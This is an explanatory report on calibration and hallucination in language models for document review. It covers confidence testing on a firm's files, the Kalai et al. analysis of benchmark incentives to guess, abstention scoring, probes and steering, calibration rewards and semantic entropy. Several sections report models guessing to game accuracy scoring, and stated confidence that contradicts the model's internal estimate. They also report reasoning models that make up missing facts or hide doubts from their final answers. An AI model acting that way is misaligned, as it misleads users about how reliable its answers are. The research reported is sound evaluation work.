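A firm that wants to know whether it can trust a tool's confidence scores will have to test the tool on the firm's own files. It needs documents for which people have already established the right answers, such as closed claims or contracts from finished deals. The sample should resemble the firm's normal work and include questions that the documents don't answer. Staff shouldn't include files they used to tune the tool's instructions, since the results would look too good.

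The tool should run exactly as it does in daily use, with an added request for a probability from 0 to 100 after each answer. Its wording should stay the same throughout, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect how the prompt is framed. "Not stated in the document" counts as an answer and needs a probability too. Two people should then grade each answer without seeing the tool's confidence, and settle any disagreements.

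Suppose a firm does this with 300 answers and gets the following results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 100% | 200 | 98% | 184 | 16 | 92% |
| 80% to 94% | 60 | 87% | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Below 80% | 40 | 65% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The tool is overconfident in every band. Its average confidence is 91.4% and its accuracy is 83%, so the calibration gap is +0.084, and the ECE with these three bins is the same. The scores still help separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.74 when answers in the same band count as ties. The firm would find 35 of the 51 errors by rereading the 100 answers in the two lower bands. The other 16 are confident wrong answers, which staff would miss if they relied on the scores.

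The firm can correct the overconfidence by replacing each band's stated confidence with its observed accuracy, so that staff see 92% instead of 98% for the top band. Isotonic regression is a more refined method. It fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy that never falls as stated confidence rises.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 graded examples. They tested it on maths questions with small open models, using scores based mostly on token probabilities, so a firm may need more examples for contracts. The firm should fit the regression on one part of its graded sample and test it on the rest.

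A correction that works for one kind of document or model may not work for another. Ma and colleagues found that corrections transferred unevenly, and one that carried over from a first dataset to a second might not work in reverse. A firm should test a correction separately on leases and insurance policies, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

Small samples limit how finely the firm can divide its results. If a tool is right on 90 of 100 answers in a band, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. With 400 answers, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%. Twenty questions about one contract give less information than twenty about different contracts, because one confusing definition can make several answers wrong at once. Adding documents is usually better than asking more questions about each one.

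## The OpenAI analysis of why models guess

A model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would give far fewer confident wrong answers. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech wrote an influential account of why models guess instead, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that the first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable and that the usual tests then reward guessing. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They added an experiment for the version published in *Nature* in April 2026.

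### Generating a statement and judging one

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would still produce some errors even if that text contained none.

The proof compares generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging test, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if the probability is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The share it gets wrong is its misclassification rate. When the same model generates text, its error rate has a lower limit:

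```
Error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate)
             − (number of valid statements / number of false ones)
             − δ
```

The second term is usually small, since wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The third, δ (delta), measures how badly calibrated the model is, in a sense explained below. If both are negligible, the error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate.

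Suppose a model has to name the birthday of someone whose birthday was not in its training data, so it gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the model rejects them all, including the right one. Valid answers make up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

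The factor of two comes from the design of the test, half of which consists of false statements in equal proportions. In the birthday example there are 364 false dates, so each makes up 1/(2 × 364) of the test. The model accepts a date only if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, so it generates any false date it accepts at least twice as often as the date appears in the test. Rejecting valid statements leads to errors less directly. A calibrated model produces as much low-probability text as the training data contains. Most of the low-probability text it produces is false, because there are too few valid statements to account for much of it.

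δ is the gap between how much of the training text the statements above the cut-off make up and how much of the model's output they make up. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, that the formula allows for a model that makes no errors because it always responds "I don't know". That one response makes up all of the model's output but very little of the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the lower limit falls to about zero.

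Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave the statements above the cut-off too much or too little probability as a group, scaling the whole group up or down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Post-training can disturb this calibration, so the bound is much less informative about finished assistants than about base models. Kalai and colleagues don't consider hallucination inevitable. They point out that a system with a calculator and a fixed list of answers could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong.

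### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound. A base model's error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus δ and some corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), didn't allow for questions or for "I don't know" answers.

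The bound uses the share of facts seen only once because that share is a good estimate of how much the training text left out. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a survey belong to species that the observer saw only once, about a fifth of the next birds will probably belong to species not yet on the list. The bound does not imply that models forget whatever they see only once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version, describes a learner that memorises every fact it has seen even once. All its errors concern facts it never saw, and its error rate is still close to the bound.

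One of the corrections shrinks slowly as the training set grows. With a million training examples it is about 12 percentage points, so if 20% of the facts were seen only once, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%, even if δ is zero. With a billion examples, the correction is about half a point.

The bound also doesn't explain some well-known errors. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones are usually mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent such facts poorly, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Invented court cases may result from both poor representation and rarity, because courts cite leading decisions often and obscure ones rarely.

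### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training removes many errors, but the tests that developers use to compare models mostly give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give that response less credit than a fair answer containing false information.

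OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Answering beats abstaining when its expected score is above zero:

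```
p − (1 − p) × L > 0
p × (1 + L) > L
p > L / (1 + L)
```

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, a misprint for 3. The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of L = 1, so a model that is only 51% sure still gains on average by answering.

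*UtilityBench* (2026) points out that to choose L for real work, someone has to put a cost on each outcome. If a right answer about a deductible saves an adjuster $10 of work and a wrong one costs the insurer $90, L is 90/10, or 9.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the scoring rule in the prompt, an approach they call an open rubric, and should do so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests that few people look at. The rule can also reward abstaining. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3 points.

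### The consistency check

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether scoring rules would affect a developer's decision to adopt a method that reduces errors. They asked four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise.

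Each arrow in the table points from the figure without the check to the figure with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
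| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

When the penalty for wrong answers was zero, the rule was never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. Choosing between answers can raise accuracy, but the gain at zero penalty doesn't show that models can abstain without lowering it.

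At L = 1, the check also raised scores when the prompt didn't mention the rule, so the penalty alone would have been enough to favour the check. Stating the rule raised scores more for the models without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and at L = 9, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Newer versions have replaced these models, which answered the questions from memory.

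### Whether models follow the stated rule

Other researchers have found even weaker responses to stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that they would lose points for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models kept answering almost every question, even at penalties where they should have abstained on most of the hard ones.

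The researchers then had software apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, because the answers that passed the threshold were right less often than the stated confidence implied.

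In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on small open models. At a 75% threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Mentioning abstention therefore had a much larger effect than changing the threshold.

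The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stated threshold, perhaps because they were stronger. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested were small or fast versions, and Moon's had at most 32 billion parameters. A buyer still shouldn't assume that a tool told to be "at least 90% sure" applies that threshold. Running the same questions with thresholds of 50% and 90% would show whether the tool's behaviour changes.

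Training seems to work better than instructions. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong one. Different penalties produced different levels of caution. Models trained for a single penalty did better than one trained to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt stated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a reward encourages a model to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

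### I-CALM

Most law firms and insurers can't retrain the models they use, but they can change the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt that includes a request for the model's confidence, a score for each outcome, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right, p, is above 70%, because p − (1 − p) must be more than 0.4.

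The researchers tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The average payoffs below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Questions answered with I-CALM | Wrong among answers, plain prompt → I-CALM | Average payoff, plain prompt → I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 53% → 36% | −0.05 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 44% → 32% | 0.11 → 0.37 |
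| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68% → 52% | −0.34 → 0.21 |

This is a real improvement for a change of prompt, but I-CALM also led the models to withhold a moderate share of correct answers. The researchers made the models guess at the questions they had declined, and found that between 12% and 20% of the answers the models could get right had been withheld. Simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable effects. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B answered almost none.

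But a model that said "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0.40, more than any of the three models scored with I-CALM. When those models chose to answer, they were still wrong about a third of the time or more, though under the scoring rule they should have been wrong less than 30% of the time.

The models don't seem to have calculated the threshold from the payoffs. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left the share of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, abstaining always scored higher than answering, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the answers it was able to get right.

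All three parts of the prompt helped. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%. The full prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other two versions in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. Zong and colleagues open their paper with someone asking how long they have to file a claim after an accident, but they tested only short factual questions with no documents supplied.

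### What carries over to document review

The bound on once-seen facts applies to facts a model recalls from training. A customer's deductible may never have appeared in the training text, so a model that hasn't seen the policy can only guess. Once the policy is in the prompt, the model can copy the figure, and how often it appeared in training no longer matters. The general bound still holds, but it allows an error rate near zero if the model can tell from the text which answers are valid.

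Rare facts therefore can't explain most of the errors in Roig's tests, where the models were given the leases. The bound is more relevant when a lawyer asks for precedents from a chatbot that has no search tool. A minor ruling mentioned once on one website is a rare fact, much like a birthday in an obituary.

Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains even when a model can retrieve documents, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards a guess whenever the search fails to settle the question.

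Document review has an advantage over trivia because "not stated in the lease", unlike "I don't know", is a claim about the lease that can be right or wrong. An accuracy test can therefore give full marks for "not stated", as long as it includes questions the documents don't answer. In the CUAD test set, 70% of the questions have no matching clause, so a model that always reported finding nothing would score 70%. A developer who tests only on questions with answers rewards a model for always reporting that it found something.

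"I don't know" is still the right response in some cases, for instance when a scan is illegible or two amendments conflict and neither has a date. Kalai and colleagues sort responses into right, wrong and abstaining, which they acknowledge is crude, and it works less well for long answers. They count a response as an error if it contains a single falsehood, but a lawyer who asks for a summary of a trial would rather have the model flag a doubtful date than withhold the whole summary.

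### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that companies would want models that abstain more. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that users would soon leave a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, according to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. He also expects the change to raise costs considerably. His argument is plausible for a free chatbot, but an insurer has more reason to accept "I don't know", since it pays for the wrong answers and has staff who can look up the rest. Kalai and colleagues' proposal could suit both kinds of user, because a prompt can tell the model to make its best guess.

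A second objection is that people seldom say how much an error would matter. Kalai and colleagues concede that real prompts rarely include a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to normal use. A vendor could put a threshold in the product's standing instructions, but one threshold won't suit every question. An error in the date of a cover letter may be harmless, while the same error in a notice deadline could lose a client the right to end a contract. A firm could set a different threshold for each kind of question, provided the model follows them.

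It is also uncertain how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues show that most tests reward guessing, but they didn't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Mohamadi and colleagues' training experiments show that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but not that leaderboards led any company to build a model that guesses. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA but made far fewer errors, so developers don't always put accuracy first.

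Many errors have causes other than guessing. Kalai and colleagues list several, including false training text, questions unlike those in training, and models poorly suited to the task. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten separate trials. The word was in the prompt, but the model processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, correctly answered 1.

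They reply that the general bound covers these causes too, since each makes it harder to tell valid statements from false ones. The bound does cover them, but a penalty for wrong answers helps only when the model can detect that it may be wrong. If a model misreads an exclusion and estimates a 95% chance that it is right, it will pass even the 90% threshold and give the wrong answer.

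## What a model registers internally and what it says

Some models' internal calculations contain a fairly good estimate of whether they will answer correctly, but the confidence they state has little to do with that estimate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found this mismatch in small open-weight models and used the internal estimate to correct the stated confidence.

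### Reading the internal estimate

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, carry what the model has worked out so far and determine which token is likely to come next. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from the activations. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

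```
Estimate = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + ... + constant
```

Researchers record the model's activations for many questions whose answers they have already graded, then fit the formula's weights to those grades. This doesn't change the model. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations must contain information about whether the model will answer correctly.

Miao and Ungar tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from four datasets: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic subjects), TriviaQA (trivia) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They measured how often a model got each question right in 50 attempts, then trained a probe to predict that accuracy from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. Another probe predicted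 the confidence the model would state if asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. In Qwen2.5 7B, the similarity between the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were almost unrelated.

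The calibration error was large in all three models, which is better evidence that the stated confidence is wrong than a right angle is. A right angle doesn't prove this, because height and weight are also at right angles on a graph, yet taller people tend to be heavier.

The relationship also depended on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar compared average activations instead of probe weights, the similarity between confidence and accuracy reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate its chances, but fell as low as −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. But the rating came first in their prompt, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the instruction to solve the problem seems to have caused the change, rather than any written reasoning.

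### Steering the stated number

Steering means adding something to a model's activations while it writes. To find out what to add, Miao and Ungar asked for confidence ratings with 11 different notes in the prompt, which produced both high and low ratings for the same question. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ratings. Adding a multiple of this difference raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. On MATH, Mistral 7B's average rating was 65% without steering and ranged from 23% to 99% with it.

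Their correction has two stages:

1. The probe reads the activations and estimates the chance that the model will get the question right. Isotonic regression then corrects the estimate.
2. Software looks up how much steering produces that level of confidence on average, and applies it while the model states its rating.

If the model would normally give a rating of 90% but the probe's estimate is 40%, the software steers the rating down to about 40%. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so the correction can't make its answers worse.

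The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH. SteerConf is an earlier method that combines ratings from cautiously and confidently worded prompts.

| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Two-stage correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

The correction cut the error by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, although the paper's text gives a range of 4 to 7. However, each corrected rating is the average of 50 steered replies, which would be expensive in daily use.

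The rating also applies to the question, not to a particular answer. If a model gave a deductible as $2,500 in one run and $5,000 in another, both answers would get the same rating. An adjuster would learn that the question is risky, but not which figure is wrong.

### How the two come apart

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that the token probabilities of Anthropic's largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse, which suggests that it may also be worse on contract questions where the right answer is "not stated".

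A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern in the base version of GPT-4 and reported that post-training worsened its calibration. Post-training hardly changed the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change.

Post-training seems to distort the information in token probabilities without destroying it. Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple temperature adjustment, which spreads the probabilities more evenly, made a post-trained model fairly well calibrated again on several tests. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models and found most overconfident. But the more accurate models still tended to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, had an average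 AUROC, which measures this tendency, of 0.86. More accurate models had higher AUROCs but were no better calibrated.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue much as Kalai and colleagues do that base models are well calibrated because pretraining tends to remove miscalibration that makes predictions worse. They add that the model must be able to predict which answer it will give before it starts writing, which is harder if it will reason at length first. In their experiments, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but models that reasoned first or had been through post-training were not reliably so.

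Ordinary training does much less to make a model's stated confidence accurate. The model learns to write "95% sure" from human text, and Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, point out that most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Putting the correct probability in the prompt may not help either. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe experiments in which a model was told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model could repeat the figure, but its token probabilities didn't match it when it simulated tosses.

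### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes the highest-scoring responses more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a confidence c, as a fraction, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

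```
Reward = y − (c − y)²        (y is 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong)
```

Since low confidence shrinks the penalty for a wrong answer, one might worry that a model could do well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

```
p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²
```

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability that the answer is right, p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero.

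Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs and requires the model to combine facts from two of them. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the task somewhat resembles reviewing an incomplete file. They then tested the model on six other datasets without further training.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
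|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding the model only for right answers reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA, but mostly because accuracy rose. Its scores match those it would have received if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse.

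The calibration reward worked much better and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still too high for an insurer to rely on the scores as given. Asking the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before rating itself cut its HotpotQA error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3 8B on maths questions and rewarded only right answers. The model's calibration error fell slightly on maths, from 0.34 to 0.32, but rose on other subjects, from 0.47 to 0.52.

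### Reasoning training and abstention

Reasoning training can also make models less likely to say that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had false premises, and others lacked necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.

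On questions they should have declined to answer, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants from which developers had made them. They did worse even on maths problems with missing information, where they often made up the missing facts. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason generally raised its accuracy but didn't improve its abstention, and sometimes worsened it.

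In *AbstentionBench*, the models' written reasoning often expressed doubts that their final answers left out. This gap resembles the one Miao and Ungar found, but it appears in text that a person can read. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

Not all post-training has this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved after each post-training stage. The first two stages mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced abstention.

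The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a small model judged their answers, which agreed with human graders 88% of the time. Google's recent results on AA-Omniscience suggest that some newer reasoning models decline to answer far more often, so the loss of caution isn't inevitable. But a buyer shouldn't assume that a product with more reasoning will be more cautious when asked about a pet deposit that the lease doesn't mention.

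### Limits of probes and confidence training

Some models' stated confidence is nearly useless as it stands. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Gemma 3 4B did so on 98% of trivia questions but answered only 57% correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, while a probe on its activations reached 0.81.

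In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli tried to train Gemma to state its confidence more accurately. Gemma answered each training question ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training Gemma on wrong answers. Almost all the remaining targets were high, so Gemma had few examples of when to be unsure. The AUROC fell to 0.51, and accuracy fell by almost eight points.

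Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, which raised the AUROC to 0.77, though accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. This second attempt wasn't preregistered and needs repeating. The model gave its confidence only as 5% or 95%, and the answers it rated at 95% were right 77% of the time.

Probes tend to be less reliable on new subjects. Damani and colleagues trained one on the HotpotQA model that had been rewarded only for right answers. The probe's calibration error was 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on the other datasets. Kapoor and colleagues also found that probes on a fixed model usually don't carry over well to new subjects. They got better results when they also adjusted the model's own features, using about 1,000 graded answers. A probe fitted to home insurance claims might therefore fail on commercial leases.

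It is also unclear how much a probe reveals about the model itself. Miao and Ungar's probe makes its estimate before the model answers, so it may partly measure how hard a question looks. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same concern about their own models, which were trained to predict whether they would know an answer. But it is encouraging for document review that the models' predicted chance of knowing an answer rose when the prompt included relevant source text, even though the training had used questions alone.

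Errors may be hardest to detect when a model internally represents the wrong answer as correct. This could happen if its training data included the same false statement about notice periods from hundreds of websites, or if it interpreted an exclusion for gradual leaks as covering all leaks. If its activations look the same as they do for a correct answer, a probe cannot detect the error from them. TruthfulQA's misconceptions would be a good test of this, but Miao and Ungar's before-and-after comparison covers only MATH. Their models were also small, and they acknowledge that larger ones may differ.

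### With only an API

Most law firms and insurers use closed models through an API, which sends text to the vendor's model and returns its reply. They can't see or change the model's activations, so only the vendor can use probes or steering. A buyer can reasonably ask whether the vendor has trained or corrected the model's confidence scores, and what kind of documents it tested them on.

Some APIs return token probabilities, which are most useful when the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no" to whether a contract has a renewal clause. Plaut and colleagues used 20 graded questions to choose a probability below which a model should abstain, and this substantially improved scores when wrong answers carried a penalty. A firm would be wise to use more. If the model reasons before answering, it has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes the final token, so that token's probability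 tends to be too high. It may still help reviewers decide which answers to check first.

A firm that can see only a model's stated confidence can try asking for it in a separate request, since stated confidence agreed better with the internal signals in Miao and Ungar's small models that way. This may not work for a large closed model, but it is easy to test on graded files. Instructions that describe when to abstain are also worth trying, because in *AbstentionBench* they increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without many more needless refusals. Searching the model's visible reasoning for doubts is less promising, because it also flagged more answerable questions.

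A more ambitious option is to train a separate checker. Kapoor and colleagues found that one model can be trained to estimate whether another model's answers are right without access to that model's activations. A firm could collect about 1,000 graded answers from its closed product and use them to train a small open-weight model to score new ones. Kapoor and colleagues tested this approach on general questions with models that are now old, so the firm would have to test it on contracts.

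## Semantic entropy: finding doubtful answers by asking several times

A firm that can't see a model's activations can still ask it the same question several times. If the answers contradict each other, some of them must be wrong, and a person should look at the document. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The two-answer consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested is a simpler form of it.

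The score is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When they repeatedly asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, though only the random choice of tokens had changed.

### How the score works

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ.
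2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Yes, the policy pays for this" and "The loss falls within the coverage" would go together despite the different wording.
3. Software computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread among them:

```
Semantic entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + ...)
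```

Each p is one group's share of the total. The standard version calculates the shares from token probabilities. A simpler "discrete" version counts the answers in each group, so it works with any chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose an adjuster asks "Is this water damage covered?" ten times. Seven answers say yes, two say no because the leak was gradual, and one says it depends on when the leak began:

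```
−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1)
= 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230
= 0.80 nats
```

Entropy is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers in one group give 0, and ten answers that all differ in meaning give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. The score applies to the question as a whole and doesn't identify the right answer. It would still be 0.80 if the two answers that said no were correct.

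Grouping can also go wrong. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. An adjuster could have the same trouble with "covered" and "covered, subject to a $5,000 deductible", so asking for short answers in a fixed form helps.

### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.69. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

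These results are less relevant to document review than they look. Some of the questions came with source passages, but the researchers withheld the passages because the models made too few errors when they had the text.

To test longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They used questions because a regenerated sentence might describe the person's family instead of their career. The average entropy of the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the method needs 18 extra answers per claim, or 360 for a claim-file summary with 20 factual claims.

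*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a method that needs fewer answers for a long text. The model writes the whole answer 25 more times, and software checks each claim against all 25 versions, recording whether each version supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. However, the entropy of these three groups is 0 if all 25 versions contradict a claim, just as it is if they all support it, because in both cases they form a single group. The number of versions that support the claim would be more useful to a reviewer.

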